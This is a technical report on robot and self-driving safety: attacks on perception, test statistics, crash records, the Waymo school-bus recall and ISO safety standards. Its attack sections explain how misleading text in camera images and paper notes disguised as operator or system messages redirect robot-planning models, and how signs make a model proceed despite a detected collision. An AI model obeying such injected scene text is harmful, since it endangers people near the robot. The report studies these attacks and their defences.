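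Like other training on altered scenes, adversarial training (training on attacked examples) helps mainly against what the examples contain. Lu and colleagues trained policies on all six of their camera attacks, then tested them on the same six in simulation. OpenVLA's average success under medium blur rose from almost zero to 44%, while its success without any attack fell by about three points. Under projected images, which the training also included, its average success rose only from 42% to 45%. The training did not include the microphone attacks. Guo and colleagues found that VLAs hardened against visual disturbances became no more robust to other kinds.

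### Words that a robot takes as orders

*VLA-RISK*, a benchmark with 296 scenarios and 3,784 test runs, compares misleading text in the picture with impossible instructions. In the visual half, a program writes false labels, actions or directions onto the camera images, such as "bottle" on a cup. In the other half, the instructions make no sense, such as a request for a "red blue cup" or for a block to go left and right at once. The benchmark covers simple robot-arm tasks, tasks in which the robot must work out what the user wants, and recorded driving scenes.

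The benchmark shows that misleading text in the picture and impossible instructions both often cause failures, but not which is worse. The paper reports average attack success rates of 39% for text and 64% for instructions, and concludes that instructions are the more damaging route. For robot arms, however, the two rates measure nearly opposite things. OpenVLA normally succeeded in 82% of one set of tasks. Misleading text lowered this to 39%, and the visual rate is the share of successes lost, (82 − 39)/82 = 52%. With impossible instructions, the arm still carried out the task 71% of the time, and the instruction rate is the share that remained, 71/82 = 87%. A policy that ignored all words would score 0%, the best possible score, on the first measure and 100%, the worst, on the second.

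Its driving results are milder. The model's predicted path was off by an average of 1.09 metres without an attack and 1.69 metres with the most harmful labels. In one scene, the words "BICYCLE ONLY" on the road led the model to leave its lane. The benchmark adds its text digitally to existing images, so the words are always sharp and well placed. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), which passed the text of signs directly to a language model, calls its success rates an upper bound because a real robot would misread some signs.

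*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real paper notes could mislead the models that plan a robot's actions. The researchers photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three baskets, and asked three models to plan where a robot should put a fruit. In 1,800 trials with each model, the notes redirected GPT-4o in 27% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5%. No robot arm carried out the plans, and all three models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current robots.

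A friendly note without an instruction never changed the plan, and neither did plain labels such as "Default fruit basket". Notes disguised as messages from the system, an operator or a safety authority redirected GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials. Stating the sorting rule in the real instruction made the attacks more successful, because a note could then claim to change the rule. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the model had usually read the note and acted on it. GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35% of trials and complied in 77% of those, while Qwen mentioned it in 24% and complied in 21%.

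A sign can also lead a model to proceed despite a danger it has detected. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put a second vehicle in front of a small robot car and asked a model to decide from the car's camera pictures whether to drive on. GPT-4o wrongly chose to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a printed sign on the second vehicle, and 92.5% with one beside it. One of its explanations mentioned a possible collision but cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

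The obvious defence is to treat text in the scene as untrusted. Samarakoon and colleagues tried three ways. Telling the model to ignore written instructions in the picture cut the notes' success rate to 7% for GPT-4o and 0.3% for Gemini. Asking the model in a separate query whether the plan matched the original command cut it to 4% and 3%, respectively. Covering all text before the model received the picture stopped every attack, but a robot that fetches medicine needs to read the label. Burbano and colleagues make the same objection for public roads, where a car may have to follow a sign held by an unfamiliar road worker. Accepting only authenticated instructions works in a household with a known set of people, but not on public roads.

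A compromise would be to let written words make a robot more cautious but never less. A "wet floor" sign could slow it down, but a "proceed" sign couldn't make it ignore an obstacle its sensors have detected. This rule would have stopped the attack on the robot car. However, a prankster could still halt a delivery robot with a sheet of paper, and stopping in the wrong place can be dangerous.

### Checking one sensor, or one moment, against another

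A car with several types of sensor can compare their readings. If the camera detects a pedestrian and the lidar finds only flat road there, the pedestrian may be a projected image. Comparing sensors makes an attack harder, but engineers can't calculate the chance that both are wrong by multiplying their separate error rates, as they would for independent faults, because an attacker who can fool both sensors will fool them at the same time.

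Li and colleagues describe a 3D-printed object that fooled camera and lidar together, and a later design aimed at camera, lidar and radar at once. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted matching false cars and pedestrians into the camera and lidar data of 400 recorded scenes, and the detector accepted 85.5% of them. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because they copied the false objects from real recordings and edited them straight into the data, so a good detector ought to accept them. On a road, an attacker would have to fool both sensors of a moving car in the same spot within a few hundredths of a second, which nobody did in this study.

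The car's rule for when its two sensors disagree also determines which attack is easier. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, an attacker can cause a crash by hiding the obstacle from one of them. If it brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker can make it brake by getting one of them to detect something that isn't there.

A robot can also check whether its readings are consistent over time. A real pedestrian doesn't appear from nowhere ten metres ahead or move at the speed of a lorry. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on automated vehicles, cites a defence that looks for objects whose movement doesn't fit their label. It also cites attacks on the trackers that such a defence would rely on. A lamp or printed pattern that stays in place is harder to detect this way, because it keeps producing the same wrong reading.

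Remembering earlier readings can even help an attacker. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that three of four commercial cars remembered a traffic sign for at least a minute after it had gone, until they drove past the spot. Suppose such a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, and one detection is enough for it to remember the sign. An attack that hides a real sign 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of hiding it all ten times (0.9¹⁰). An attack that creates a false sign needs to work only once, so a 10% chance each time gives it a 65% chance overall.

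### How realistic is the threat?

Many of the largest effects come from simulation or edited data, but printed patterns and signs also mislead real robots in the laboratory. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports that one printed pattern cut OpenVLA's success rate on a real robot arm from 72% to 12% at one task and from 58% to 8% at another, with 50 attempts per condition.

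Commercial cars have proved harder to fool. Wang and colleagues drove their four cars at 5 miles per hour past altered stop and speed-limit signs on the roof of a car park. They tried 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. In 28 of them the attack failed every time, and in the other two it hid a stop sign from the same car in every run. The original papers on these attacks had reported an average success rate of 52% on models the attackers hadn't trained against. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs explains much of the resistance. It can't explain all of it, because the one car without such a memory resisted every attack and the car that was fooled had one.

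Attacks on lidar have worked on real hardware, but under narrow conditions. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) hid objects from a moving vehicle's lidar in 83.5% of attempts, with the vehicle travelling at under 10 kilometres per hour and the attacker within 4 metres. A car at 50 kilometres per hour would be that close to a roadside attacker for about 0.6 seconds, although an attacker driving alongside could stay close for longer. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to deceive lidar, in dry weather and at low speed. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) misled software that works out a vehicle's position from lidar, causing errors of at least 4.2 metres in real-world tests, which is more than the width of a lane.

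All of these are experiments by researchers. The investigations into the Tempe crash, Tesla's crashes in poor visibility and Waymo's flooded cars all pointed to ordinary causes. That is some reason to worry more about accidents than attacks, but an attack may be hard to distinguish from an accident afterwards. An attacker can switch off a lamp or take down a sign within seconds, and unless the robot has kept its raw images, the log may contain only a missed detection.

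Watanabe and colleagues argue that researchers should make VLAs cope with ordinary changes before studying sophisticated attacks. Their results support this, since a randomly placed lamp was enough to cut success from 89% to 8%, and badly aimed lamps are far more common than sabotage. Someone who can get close enough to put a pattern on the table can often do harm more simply, for instance by pushing a box into the arm's path.

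Attackers are worth taking seriously because a sheet of paper costs almost nothing and a robot in a public place can't control who comes near it. One design may also work on every robot that runs the same policy. Ma and colleagues add that changes to the surroundings bypass digital defences and can keep working after a software update. An attacker can also create conditions that would almost never arise by chance, so a low accident rate does little to show that a robot is safe from attack.

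For today's robot arms, ordinary changes are probably a bigger danger than deliberate attacks, and making the arms handle those changes will also stop the easiest attacks. It won't stop all of them, since LaWAM coped well with a random pattern on the table but not with one designed to mislead a different policy.

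## How can anyone measure whether such a robot is safe?

Suppose a robot arm works beside a dummy hand for 20 trials and never hits it. An arm that hits the hand in 14% of trials would still complete 20 trials without a hit about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 20 trials without a hit rule out hit rates above about 14% at 95% confidence, but any lower rate remains possible.

After *n* clean trials, the highest failure rate *p* that remains plausible is the solution of

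(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to 3/*n* once there are more than about 30 trials.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Success rates are uncertain for the same reason. If a robot succeeds in 95 of 100 attempts, its long-run success rate could be anywhere from roughly 89% to 98%.

Serious injuries take much longer to rule out because the acceptable rate is so low. To show that a robot fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, a company needs about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years of continuous work by one robot. If one such failure occurs during the test, the company needs 4.7 million hours. Safety standards use limits of this size for some performance levels, which are grades for the parts of a machine that prevent injury. Agility reports 65,000 hours of operation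 for its Digit robots. Even if nobody was hurt in that time, this would only rule out rates above one injury in about 22,000 hours, or one every two and a half years for a robot that runs continuously.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If a company runs 30 trials in each of ten rooms, and the arm fails only in rooms with low sun, the 300 trials amount to a test of ten rooms. Having no failures in ten rooms is compatible with the arm failing in up to 26% of rooms.

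Engineers can save most of the testing time by staging the dangerous moments. Suppose someone reaches into the arm's path once in 100 hours, and the arm can injure people only then. One injury per million hours is then one in 10,000 reaches, and 30,000 reaches without harmful contact would rule out a higher rate. With a dummy hand that reaches in once a minute, this takes 500 hours instead of 3 million. But the dummy has to reach as people do, at every angle and speed and in every light, and the test doesn't cover dangers that nobody thought to stage.

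### Two results from November 2026

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest VLA on 10 November. The model's best-known result comes from a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, where Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids sorted loose metal brackets into containers. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

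*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) points out that Google did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, their long-run success rate could be from roughly 80% to 99%. With 960 successes in 1,000, it would be between 95% and 97%. The meaning of the rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If an attempt is one bracket and a container needs 20, a robot with a 96% success rate would fill only 44% of containers without an error (0.96²⁰).

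The figure doesn't carry over to other work either. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging cup and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model's rates were 0%, 29% and 0%, so progress is fast. But a buyer would have to measure the rate again for each new job.

None of these rates measures injury. To learn about injuries, Google would have to count the robot's contacts with people, measure the force of each contact and record how close the robot came to people it didn't touch. The company's robot models are designed to stop work when someone enters their operating area, but Google DeepMind calls this ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

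Google also reported that Gemini 4 Argon, a general model that helped develop the new VLA, resisted 99.5% of attempts to talk it into unsafe actions, compared with 82% for an earlier robot model. News reports disagree on whether this score comes from ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a benchmark the company released the same day. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), the company describes that benchmark as a test of unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks, not a broad measure of robot safety. A robot that refuses every such request could still fail to detect a hand among the brackets.

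The second result concerns general-purpose language models. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had them control a simulated humanoid with a camera in its head and two three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, each model practised five times, kept the notes and code it had written, and then made ten scored attempts in new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

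The first model's lead is probably real, but the gap between the other two could easily be chance. Success also varied widely between tasks, which the total doesn't show. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor, but in only 31 of 70 attempts at the other tasks. None of the models put even one item of laundry into the washing machine and left it there.

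Most of the success criteria concern the final result. For example, the box must rest on the shelf with the robot's hands away from it, or at least 150 millilitres of water must pass through a coffee dripper with no more than 5% spilled. A robot could swing its arm through the place where a person would normally stand and still meet these criteria. The walking task comes closest to measuring safety, because the robot had to reach its goal without moving any packages, and every model did so in every trial. But ten successful walks by one model are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, and the task didn't test whether the robot would avoid a person who stepped into its path.

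量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes a test by the robotics company XDOF that records more of what matters for safety, because people labelled collisions and failed grasps as well as successes. Two-armed robots attempted 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. Even if a robot had no collisions in 30 attempts at a task, its true collision rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

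### Which perception errors matter

Testing whole robots is slow, so engineers also test the perception system on its own with recorded images. These tests are cheap and repeatable, but detection accuracy is a poor measure of safety because it counts every miss equally. A detector that misses five of 1,000 objects scores 99.5%, but if those five are people stepping into the road, it is much less safe than a detector that misses 20 parked cars in side streets and scores 98%.

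Several researchers have therefore proposed scoring a detector by how its errors change the robot's plan. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, a paper from 2023, works out when an error has this effect for a planner that picks the action with the highest expected utility. If *p*(*s*) is the probability that the perception system gives to situation *s*, the planner slows down when

Σ *p*(*s*) × [utility of slowing in *s* − utility of driving on in *s*] > 0

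Say that slowing is worth 100 points more than driving on if a person is in the lane, and 1 point less otherwise.

| Estimate | Person in lane | Person on pavement | Nobody | Total | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 45% | 50% | +4.05 | Slow |
| First error | 5% | 5% | 90% | +4.05 | Slow |
| Second error | 0.5% | 49.5% | 50% | −0.5 | Drive on |

The first error shifts 40 percentage points of probability but doesn't affect the car's choice, because the car should do the same whether the pavement is empty or not. The second shifts only 4.5 points, but the car no longer slows. An error can also help. If the system put the chance of a person in the lane at 10%, the car would have a stronger reason to slow, which was already the right choice. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) proves that, in general, some errors don't affect the choice, some harm it and some favour the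 best action.

An earlier metric does something similar with a planner trained on human driving. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) runs the planner once with the real objects and once with the detected ones, then measures how much the two plans differ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *P* ln(*P*/*Q*). Here *P* and *Q* are the probabilities the planner gives to each movement in the first and second run. If a missed pedestrian changes the chance of braking from 90% to 10%, the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.8. If a missed car in a side street doesn't change the plan, the divergence is 0. People without special training who compared detection errors agreed with this metric significantly more often than with the standard ones.

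*Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) multiplies the error for each road user by a weight based on how sensitive the car's plan is to that person or vehicle. A ten-centimetre error therefore counts for more with a cyclist just ahead than with one who has already turned onto another road.

These three methods evaluate perception at a single moment. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) instead reviews the robot's past actions and computes its regret, or how much better another action would have been given what was really there. In a toy test, a simulated robot had learned to head for one flag if its path was clear and another if it detected an obstacle. The researchers made its sensor miss the obstacle in one run, and the metric identified that run as a failure. A robot's owner could use such a score to search thousands of hours of recordings for the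 few worth studying.

All these metrics inherit the faults of the planner they use. Uber's software in Tempe did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. A planner with that gap might drive on even if the detector found a pedestrian at the kerb, so the metric would count missing that pedestrian as harmless. Some metrics also treat an error that causes a needless detour like one that causes a collision, as long as both change the plan equally. A VLA may have no list of detected objects to score. For pipelines, planner-aware scores are clearly better than plain accuracy for choosing between two detectors, but they don't give an injury rate.

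### Simulation and real robots

A simulator can run thousands of robots at once and put a simulated child in the path of each without endangering anyone. To check whether the results hold on real machines, researchers usually run several control policies both in simulation and on real robots, then compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation is 1 if the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

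Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives scores from the firm's test on physical robot arms, which readers can compare with scores from its test on a simulated humanoid. The scores run from 0 to 100, and the simulated test gives partial credit.

| Model | Simulated humanoid | Physical arms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 75 |
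| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 78 |

The correlation is about 0.53, and the second and third places are swapped. This comparison isn't enough to judge the simulator, because the robots and tasks differ and three models are far too few. Two unrelated sets of three scores would have a correlation above 0.99 or below -0.99 about one time in eleven. Published correlations often rest on only a few policies, so the number of policies matters as much as the coefficient.

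Simulated success rates can also be wrong even when they correlate highly with real ones. If three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated attempts and 45%, 35% and 25% of real ones, the correlation is 1, yet the simulator overstates success by 45 points. This error doesn't affect which policy ranks best, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether any of them is safe enough. In the tests with projected images, simulation overstated π0's success by more than 45 points.

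Simulators reproduce some sensors better than others. Cameras are the easiest to simulate, because film and games have driven decades of work on rendering light, though glare inside a lens is still difficult. A simulator can compute most lidar returns by tracing straight lines to known surfaces, but fog and wet roads make this harder. Radar waves bounce between several surfaces before they return, so small errors in a simulated surface's shape or material can create or remove a ghost object.

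Touch is even harder to simulate, because the reading depends on tiny deformations of soft material, and errors matter because robot arms injure people through contact. Suppose a fingertip compresses by one millimetre when it presses on a cup with 3 newtons. If the simulated cup is half a millimetre out of place, the force is wrong by 1.5 newtons, while the camera picture looks the same. The simulator also needs the right friction, which a little water can halve, and has to reproduce how the skin sticks and slips at the edge of the contact. Real fingertips also differ, so even a perfect model of one may be wrong for its replacement.

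Soft objects cause similar problems. Every model failed the laundry task in Artificial Analysis' simulation, while GPT-6.2 Astra unfolded a T-shirt on XDOF's physical arms. Loading a machine may be harder than unfolding a shirt, but a failure with simulated cloth can also come partly from how the cloth is simulated.

A learned world model is a network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's movement. Engineers train it on recordings instead of building the scene by hand, and the policy then acts inside the predicted video. The video can look very realistic, and a new scene may need only a photograph. But errors add up over a long prediction, and recordings of robots at work contain very few collisions with people. So if an arm swings towards someone, the network may predict that the person steps aside, or that the arm passes through them.

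A world model may also share the policy's blind spots if both learned from the same demonstrations. If hands never appeared in the recordings, a hand could confuse the policy and also be missing from the test meant to reveal that problem. According to Gasgoo, Google used Gemini 4 Argon both to generate simulated training data and to analyse failed tasks. This speeds up development, but a kind of accident that the model can't depict might be missing from both training and testing.

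Real trials avoid these errors but are slow, and a laboratory tends to use its own tables, lamps and objects. *RoboArena* (2025) spreads the trials over a network of volunteers who choose their own tasks and surroundings. Each volunteer runs two policies on the same task and records which did better. Software then combines these preferences into one ranking. With more than 600 comparisons of seven policies, the ranking was more accurate than one from conventional tests at a central site.

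Seven policies make 21 pairs, so 600 comparisons are about 29 per pair if they are evenly spread. If one policy wins 20 of 29, its true chance of winning is between 51% and 83%. Indirect comparisons narrow this range somewhat, since a policy that beats a strong rival is probably also better than a weak one. But a ranking is only relative, so the best of seven policies may still hit people. A volunteer may also prefer a policy because it finishes faster.

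Test results also go out of date quickly. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), nine of the ten highest-ranked robot policies in November 2026 were less than three months old. In XDOF's T-shirt test, earlier models had failed all 143 valid attempts to unfold the shirt, which puts their success rate below about 2%, but then a new model succeeded. The 2% bound was correct for the models XDOF had tested but didn't apply to the new one. In the same way, a record of 143 attempts without an injury would not show whether a new model is safe.

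### What crash records can show

Automated cars have now driven enough miles for their crashes to provide statistical evidence about safety. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. In December 2025, the company said its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries. Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR, adds that independent analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer.

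Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Suppose human drivers would have had 40 serious-injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had four. Allowing for luck, four crashes are compatible with a long-run average of about one to ten, so the reduction would be between 74% and 97%.

It is harder to show that the human drivers faced the same conditions. Waymo decides where and when its cars drive, and it has suspended service in some storms and taken its cars off freeways, while people still drive in both. Its cars are also newer than average, and new cars protect people better in a crash. Other differences make Waymo look worse. For example, many human drivers never report minor scrapes. A fair comparison needs human crashes of the same severity, on the same kinds of street, at the same hours and in the same weather.

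The transport writer David Zipper argued in Bloomberg in January 2026 that nobody yet knows whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. His claim was reasonable for deaths. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles of driving in the United States, so a fleet as deadly as the average driver would have a 30% chance of covering 100 million miles without a death. A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is lower. Waymo's advantage over human drivers on injuries looks too large to be explained entirely by differences in the comparison, although those differences could well change its size.

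Tesla's statistics are much weaker evidence. The company's finance chief reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Elon Musk used a chart to claim 85% fewer crashes. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal described problems with these comparisons in a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), drawing largely on a Reuters investigation.

Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a car was towed away. Far more crashes lead to a tow than to an airbag deployment. If two equally safe fleets each had ten towed cars per 10 million miles, four of them with deployed airbags, counting four for one fleet and ten for the other would make the first look 60% safer. Tesla could have used federal figures for airbag crashes instead. It also compared its cars with the whole US fleet,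 which is much older.

Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was active within the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes over, then hits something eight seconds later, Tesla doesn't count the crash. The longer window also includes some crashes that the driver caused after switching the system off. It is still better for finding defects, because investigators need a report to examine a crash and can exclude the irrelevant ones later.

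Tesla's count misses some crashes, and the most severe ones can be missing most often. The cars report over a mobile connection, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data. The senators write that this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes.

Even a perfect crash count would measure FSD and its driver together. If the driver prevents 99 of every 100 crashes that the software would have caused, a low crash rate is weak evidence of how well the cameras and software would do alone. Drivers may also switch FSD off when the road gets difficult, which leaves it with the easier miles.

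Outsiders can't easily correct these figures. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive, so its crash records alone don't give a crash rate per mile. According to the letter, Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts crash details as confidential. The senators asked the agency to collect mileage, road types and operating conditions. They also want reports of incidents other than crashes, such as traffic violations and cars blocking ambulances, which an injury rate doesn't count.

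### What an update does to earlier evidence

A fleet's record covers many versions of its software. Waymo's cars drove about 2 million miles a week in late 2025. If the company released a new version every six weeks, each would cover 12 million miles. If no events occurred in those miles, they would rule out rates above one in 4 million miles. That is useful for minor crashes, but each version would be replaced before it could be tested for deaths, which human drivers cause about once in 80 million miles.

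Discarding all earlier miles after each update would be too strict. If an update changes only how the car pulls in to pick up a passenger, its earlier record at junctions is still good evidence. Engineers can also replay old recordings through the new software to find where it would have acted differently. But a replay can't show how other people would have responded to the new action, and a small change in one component can alter how another behaves, as happened with Waymo's cars and school buses.

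### Waymo and the school buses

In US states such as Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. Austin's school district documented 19 cases of Waymo's cars passing its buses. Michigan Public reports that in one case, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road.

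According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars had stopped or were stopping for school buses but then moved off too early. Waymo did not describe the problem as a failure to detect the buses. It had designed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. While a car waited, its software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

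This feature had been in the software for some time without causing the problem, until the release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The new predictions caused the software to wrongly classify its own vehicle as blocking the bus. Neither tests of the feature with the old predictions nor the 100 million miles the fleet had driven before the release could have revealed this.

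The first event Waymo later traced to this fault was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then continued. In October, engineers noticed that cars were passing buses more often and found the cause. They installed an update across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, and Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. It noted that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, which probably made them less dangerous than a distracted driver passing one.

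The 12 citations fell within 50 days, or about 1.7 a week. If the fault had remained, the chance of two school weeks without a citation would have been about 3%. Two weeks were therefore enough to tell whether the update had done something, but showing that it had cut the rate by 90% would take about 18 weeks without a citation. Citations are also a rough measure, because they depend on a camera or a police officer recording the event, and Austin alone counted more incidents than Waymo counted citations.

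Incidents continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin on 12 January 2026. Shortly before 8 a.m., in clear weather and daylight, a bus on East Oltorf Street was picking up students with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

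From the outside, this looks like the same failure as in the autumn, and it was no less dangerous for the children at the bus, but the cause seems to be different. With the recalled software, the car decided on its own to clear the way. In January it stopped and asked for help, then moved after receiving a wrong answer. The November update may therefore have fixed the original fault, but a count of passed buses would not show this.

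Perception played a larger part in the January incident than in the recall. The car's question to the remote worker suggests that its software couldn't reliably detect whether the bus's signals were active, although the conditions were good. Stopping to ask was sensible, but it made safety depend on the worker, who gave the wrong answer. The NTSB's account doesn't give a reason for the mistake. The worker may have had a poor view, misread the picture or judged it too quickly.

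Waymo could limit the damage from such answers by requiring a second worker to confirm that a suspected school bus is inactive. Waiting for the second answer would do little harm because the car is already stopped. But both workers would probably see the same images, so a blurred or badly timed one could mislead them both.

A Waymo car and five ordinary passenger vehicles with human drivers passed the bus that morning. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers would require knowing how many stopped buses each group met and how many it passed. Miles driven are a poor substitute because a car can cover hundreds of miles during the school holidays without meeting a school bus.

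Another Waymo passed a school bus on a special-needs route two days later. The NTSB was still investigating both incidents when it published its account in March, and had not determined a probable cause. The car's logs should show the probability the software assigned to the signals being active, and the remote worker's screen recording, if Waymo kept one, would show whether the stop arms were visible.

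## What protects people when the learned perception is wrong?

The Waymo that stopped for a school bus in Austin relied on a remote worker to check what its software couldn't make out, and the worker gave the wrong answer. Factories have long used a simpler check called a safety function, a part of the machine whose only job is to prevent injury, such as by stopping a robot when someone comes close. In the classical design, it has its own sensor, small computer and connection to the brakes, so it can stop the robot whatever the main software commands.

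A light curtain's signal needs almost no interpretation. When anything blocks a beam, whether a hand or a falling box, the safety controller stops the arm, regardless of whether a VLA was moving it. Because the system has so few parts, engineers can list most of the ways they can fail, such as a broken wire or a stuck relay, and design the circuit so that these failures also stop the arm. They can't write such a list for a network with millions of learned numbers.

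The separation works only if nobody undoes it, as Uber did in Tempe when it switched off Volvo's emergency braking.

### How reliable a safety function has to be

ISO 13849, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades the reliability of a safety function from a to e. Each grade, called a performance level, corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if the function would no longer protect someone who needed it.

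| Level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |

Designers usually reach level d or e by building two channels that check each other. If one relay sticks, the second still stops the arm, and a self-test finds the stuck relay before the other fails.

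Agility's Digit humanoid has had a safety controller with functions at level d since before the current model, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. In a fleet of 500 such robots, each working 6,000 hours a year, level d allows between 0.3 and 3 dangerous failures a year in total. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because an injury also requires a person to be in the robot's way before someone finds the fault.

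These figures cover equipment faults, but not cases where the camera and computer work perfectly and the detector still misses a person. Suppose people approach each of the 500 robots ten times an hour and the detector misses one approach in 10,000, which would be very good for a neural network. The fleet would miss 3,000 approaches a year, a thousand times the highest number of failures that level d allows. A robot with a level d controller can therefore be much less reliable at stopping for people than level d requires of the controller.

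### Keeping a safe distance

Industrial robots can work without a fence if they slow or stop as people approach. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the first part of the revised ISO 10218, lists this "speed and separation monitoring" among the capabilities for collaborative applications. The formula for the distance comes from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, and is now part of ISO 10218-2:2025, which covers robots as installed. In simplified form, the robot must begin its stop while the person is still at least this far away:

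*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *d*ₛ + *M*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed, *t*ᵣ the time the system takes to react, *t*ₛ the time the robot then takes to stop, and *d*ₛ the distance it covers while stopping. *M* combines a margin for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, a margin for error in the person's measured position, and a margin for error in the robot's.

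Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.3 seconds to react, and the robot then takes another 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. The person covers 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 metres before the robot is still, and the robot covers 0.3 metres before it starts to brake. With margins totalling 0.2 metres, the required separation is 1.12 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.82 metres.

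If perception takes another 0.2 seconds, the person and the robot both keep moving for that long, which adds (1.6 + 1) × 0.2 = 0.52 metres. The required distance between them rises to 2.34 metres, so even if the slower perception never causes an accident, the area of floor that has to stay clear around the robot grows by about 65%.

If a detector loses a person for six frames of 30-frame-per-second video, it causes a 0.2-second delay, so an engineer can allow for brief misses by adding distance. Added distance can't protect someone the detector never finds, because the formula has no term for an undetected person. Its position margin only covers errors in locating a detected person, such as when they stand 10 centimetres from where the system puts them.

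Classical installations mostly avoid this problem with laser scanners, which measure the distance to anything in a flat plane near the floor. The scanner only has to detect that something is there, not recognise it as a leg. It can still miss a hand that reaches over the plane, and because it can't tell a person from a stray box, it stops the robot for both.

### Limiting force and speed

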